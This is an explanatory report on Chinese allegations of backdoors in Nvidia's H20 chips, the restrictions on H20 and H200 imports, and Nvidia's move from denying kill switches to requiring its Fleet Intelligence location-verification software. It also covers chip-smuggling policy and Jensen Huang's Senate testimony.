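State media took up the case at once with a 1 August commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. International news outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and took it as a message from the leadership. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the paper had never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's editors, had posted it to a WeChat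 account in a chatty style, with a video version, and signed off as the "Party newspaper commentary guy". Bandurski reads it as an attack-dog tactic, official enough to intimidate Nvidia but well below a formal reprimand.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a second commentary on 10 August. It went further than the CAC and alleged that hardware backdoors in Nvidia chips could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Sun's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. It also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it". Those complaints are reasons to prefer another product but have no bearing on whether the chip has a backdoor.

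Chinese authorities were meanwhile privately discouraging H20 purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest against state enterprises or private companies using H20s for government or national security work.

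In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, but this time China held up the sales. Nvidia had earned nothing from H200s in China by May 2026, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know whether China would let any in. In July, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained how many they needed and why. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, adds that buyers had to justify choosing Nvidia over a Chinese alternative.

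The first H200s were delivered in August under case-by-case import licences, and most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne (2026), in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

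On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason, so it is unclear how far the Chinese limits explain the halt.

Chinese officials' public objections in late 2026 were about trade and sovereignty. On 13 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about US efforts, including chip bills in Congress, to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power abroad. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China opposed the abuse of export controls and the disruption of supply chains (iFeng's *外媒称英伟达芯片出现在上海数据中心，外交部回应* (2026)). Four days later another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the new US rule on remote access economic coercion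 and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The same day, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). None of these replies repeated the backdoor allegation, but the reporters had not asked about it.

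### Explanations of China's motives

People close to the CAC told Chen that the summons was a precaution. They said the regulator was worried about future risks, amid warnings that the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely, and wanted to put Nvidia and other American chip firms on notice. This is the most charitable reading of the CAC's evidence, since proposals in Congress and talk of mature technology show little about the H20 but are sensible reasons to worry about later chips. The reported guidance, which was strictest for government and security work, also fits this account. The timing fits only partly. The summons came around the time of the AI Action Plan, but the H20 had been on sale for well over a year, with the same closed design, before the CAC publicly questioned it.

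Chen, who advises clients at the consultancy The Asia Group, thought the summons was mainly political. It came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and did not stop sales. He took it as a signal to a domestic audience and a way for China to present itself as a buyer that could walk away. He also expected H20 sales to big Chinese technology companies to stay strong. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that officials were telling firms to avoid the chip, which suggests he underestimated how far Beijing would go to discourage purchases.

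Others stress the benefit to Chinese chipmakers. Liang Zhenpeng, an industry observer quoted by Chinascope, predicted that the affair would speed up the adoption of domestic processors, and an executive at a medical AI company said his firm was already testing more of them. Liang's prediction concerns effects, so it is weaker evidence of intent than the later reporting on the H200. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times attributes the import delays partly to Chinese concern that a flood of American processors would hold back the country's own industry, and says Beijing also cited cybersecurity. Analysts told Feng that the July easing was a "middle-ground solution", meant to relieve a shortage of computing power while domestic chipmakers caught up.

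The treatment of the H200 favours this last explanation, at least for 2026. A regulator who believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch would have little reason to ask buyers whether a Chinese chip could replace them, or to let in 10,000 per company. Rationing makes more sense as a way to protect a market for domestic chips. It would also limit how much China could lose if Washington cut off supplies, a security concern that does not depend on any chip having a backdoor. The H20 summons is harder to interpret because the CAC published so little.

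## Nvidia's position, from denial to required software

Nvidia has said since August 2025 that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence that they do. Its position on location software, however, has changed. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software, which it now calls Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the software mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States.

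### The August 2025 post

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025, five days after the CAC's summons. He was answering both policymakers who wanted kill switches in chips and people who suspected the chips already had them.

Reber mainly argues that a hard-wired control creates a single point of failure. Anyone who steals or works out the command that triggers a kill switch could stop every chip that has the switch. Nvidia could not fix this with an update because the weakness would be in the hardware. Reber lists systems that use Nvidia chips, including MRI scanners, air traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could be dangerous.

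Reber then turns to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption scheme that CSIS also likens to the bill. Two agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a phone call. He recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, that it created central weaknesses adversaries could exploit, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

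Finally, Reber rejects a comparison with the "find my phone" and "remote wipe" features on smartphones. He writes that those are optional software under the user's control, whereas a hard-wired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that the user could not remove. He likens this to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The post never mentions location. Its denial of spyware would cover a chip that secretly reported its location, but not a location check that Nvidia documented and the customer agreed to. A second denial later that month didn't cover such a check either. After Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments, Nvidia said it did not install "secret tracking devices" in its products, a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Nvidia*.

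### Does the argument count against location checks?

Most of the post is about remote disabling, and its argument is much weaker against a function that only reports location. An attacker who took over a delay-based system's servers could learn roughly where chips were or send investigators false results, but could not switch off a scanner. The Chip Security Act also exempts chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it probably would not cover most of Reber's examples.

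The argument about single points of failure applies to location checks in a weaker form. A check adds software that uses a chip's signing key and exchanges messages with outside servers, and such software can have bugs. A central register of chips would be a more serious risk because it would list the locations and users of exported AI chips in one place. That list would be far more useful to a spy or saboteur than a chip's rough distance from Singapore.

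Clipper is a useful precedent, though partly for a different reason from the one Reber gives. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption but block investigators' access by forging the data field that provided it, which was protected by a checksum of only 16 bits. Similarly, a smuggler could forge a chip's location reply while the chip kept working. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the check, but it does not endanger an honest owner. Reber's point about confidence, which CSIS also makes, applies more directly to location verification.

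Reber also cites Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could let a program read data it should not have had access to. Governments and industry moved quickly to fix them. But these were accidents that nobody wanted to keep, while a documented location check would be added deliberately for a purpose. Whether it is worth the added risk depends on how it works.

Supporters of verification reply that it needs no control over the chip and, as Transformer notes, relies on an identity feature that modern GPUs already have. Experts cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* also think location checks need not weaken a chip's security. Their argument depends on careful engineering, but it is a response to the claim that any location check must be a backdoor.

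The smartphone comparison supports Nvidia's position less well than Reber suggests. A phone's owner controls the tracking feature and wants it to work because it protects against theft. Whoever controls a smuggled chip wants to hide its location. If that person can switch the check off, it will mostly confirm the locations of honest customers' chips. Reber is right that consent separates a feature from a backdoor, but requiring consent also makes the feature less effective against smuggling.

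### The software that Nvidia built

Four months after the post, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a copy of the Reuters report, Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in the preceding months. It would be an optional update that customers installed themselves.

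Nvidia described the same software in December 2025 as a way to keep data centres running efficiently. The customer installs a program, called an agent, which collects data from each server's GPUs. The data include:

- power use and temperature;
- how busy the chips are, and their memory bandwidth;
- the health of the connections between chips;
- errors and software settings.

The agent sends all this to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can view it on a dashboard and generate reports. Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot change a chip's settings or operation. By that description, the software can report on a chip but cannot restrict or disable it.

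The software estimates which country a chip is in by combining attestation with network delay. The attestation comes from the chips' "confidential computing" features, which protect data even while a chip is processing it and let a customer confirm that a distant machine contains a genuine Nvidia chip. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) explains that the software then infers the country or region from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Those servers serve as landmark servers, and the estimate should be precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not from nearby parts of Malaysia.

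Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, its newest at the time, while it examined options for older ones. The H100 and H20 belong to the earlier Hopper generation, so the feature did not initially cover the H20, which China had summoned Nvidia about, or many of the chips that smugglers had probably moved by then.

Nvidia was reluctant to discuss location in public. Its December post does not mention estimating which country a chip is in. The closest feature it describes is a dashboard view by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, but this label does not prove where the machines are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's location. MIT Technology Review later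 wrote that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate the country, but would not elaborate on whether it could help prevent smuggling. Both reports can be true if Nvidia told Reuters about the feature but left it out of its formal announcement.

In May 2026 Nvidia published a technical post, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, which again opened with the problems of running large data centres, such as overheating and misconfigured drivers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three uses for the service: viewing a worldwide fleet, monitoring the chips' health and verifying their integrity through cryptography. The service is free and open source.

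The cryptographic check matters most for detecting smuggling, because it can tie a report to a particular chip. How firmly it ties the timing to that chip is less clear. A smuggler could leave a server in Singapore to run the agent and move the GPUs to China. If Nvidia times only the agent's replies, the chips will appear to be in Singapore. If it times a fresh reply that the chip itself must sign, the extra delay will reveal the move, because each message has to travel to China and back.

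Nvidia's announcements of December 2025 and November 2026 do not make clear which of these the software does, and they give no margin of error or checking frequency. Customers can read the agent's published code to see what it collects, which is a reasonable answer to fears of spyware. The code alone would not show them how accurately Nvidia's servers infer a country from a delay.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Bill Foster

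Foster, a co-lead of the Chip Security Act, described private talks with Nvidia in MIT Technology Review's *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling* (12 November 2026). He said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

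Foster's is the only account of the talks, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia had by then released software with much of the necessary technology. The admission is also limited, because being able to build a location check does not mean being able to build one that a determined smuggler cannot defeat. Foster said he did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

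His planned follow-up bill would be harder to reconcile with Reber's post. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a blog's summary of the same article, the bill would require licences for advanced GPUs and a check for a valid licence before a chip could connect. That suggests a technical lock, which would let whoever ran the check keep a chip offline, so Reber's warnings about single points of failure would apply in full.

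Bot Mutiny also reports that in October 2026 the magazine asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia declined to answer directly. It sent a statement that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called a drop in the bucket compared with the computing power China already had. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's uncertain median estimate that smuggled hardware supplies about a third of that computing power.

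### The November 2026 requirement

By 30 November, Nvidia was presenting the software as a tool against smuggling. It announced that day that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be.

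For comparison, 100,000 is about a fifth of the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. The figure shows that the software works at a useful scale, but not that it catches smugglers, because installation was optional until the announcement and smugglers had no reason to install it.

Non-US neoclouds are a sensible place to start. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, is one. But many other owners and handlers of Nvidia's chips remain outside the requirement:

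- US neoclouds, apparently even where they run data centres abroad;
- the large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google;
- companies, universities and governments that buy chips for their own use;
- server makers, distributors and resellers, which handle the chips before anyone switches them on.

The announcement does not define a neocloud, give a start date or say whether the requirement covers chips that customers already have. It also does not say what Nvidia will do if a customer refuses, or whether Nvidia will alert BIS to a suspicious reading. As described, the tool helps customers produce evidence when BIS audits them, which is less than continuous government monitoring.

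Some companies that are not required to use the software may adopt it anyway. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would use it if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. Exports to Malaysia now need a licence, so the incentive could be strong, but only if BIS favours companies that use the software when it decides on licences. Nvidia's announcement does not promise that it will.

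### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. He said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. McGuire writes that Huang said he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

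Huang testified that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). This is an obstacle to tracking because Nvidia may know which manufacturer received a chip without knowing who eventually installed it.

Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The December 2025 announcement had not mentioned this purpose. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so.

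The exchange about Megaspeed shows why a technical check could help. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections. Huang said that during them Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but he still said he had not believed it was diverting chips. If Nvidia had required every chip to respond to a timed message, it could have compared the responses with a list of serial numbers and asked about any chips that did not respond, without having to open the boxes.

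Huang's written statement does not mention the Chip Security Act. The 30 November announcement backs legislation that would give the new remote access rules a firmer legal basis, but on smuggling it says only that Nvidia looks forward to working with Congress and the administration. Nvidia has therefore accepted a form of location verification without endorsing the bill that would make some form of checking compulsory. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia can handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

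### What changed and what did not

Nvidia still makes the same claim about its hardware as it did in August 2025. Fleet Intelligence does not contradict that claim, because the customer installs the software openly and the software cannot stop a chip. But Reber had separated good software from bad controls by whether the user could choose, and Nvidia has changed that condition. A foreign neocloud will know about the software and may accept it as a term of doing business, but it can no longer decline it.

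| | Hard-wired control, as Reber opposed it | Opt-in software, December 2025 | Nvidia's requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to use it | The government | The customer | Nvidia, for non-US neoclouds |
| Can it stop a chip? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can see the data | Depends on the design | The customer, through a portal that Nvidia hosts | The same, plus BIS in an audit |
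| Main way round it | Defeat the control in the chip | Do not install it | Get chips through a company it does not cover |

Requiring the software is clearly a better check on smuggling than making it optional, because a neocloud that refuses to install it draws attention to itself. The requirement also avoids the worst danger of a hard-wired kill switch. But Nvidia wrote the rule, runs the portal and can change the terms, and it earns money from the customers it is checking. If a customer refuses, Nvidia's obvious penalty is to stop selling to them, which costs Nvidia revenue and may not work.

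According to McGuire, Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list. One possible supplier was Aivres, the US affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US trade restrictions. Huang told senators that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. The Chip Security Act's requirement would also apply when a reseller passed a chip on abroad, although Commerce could still accept paperwork.
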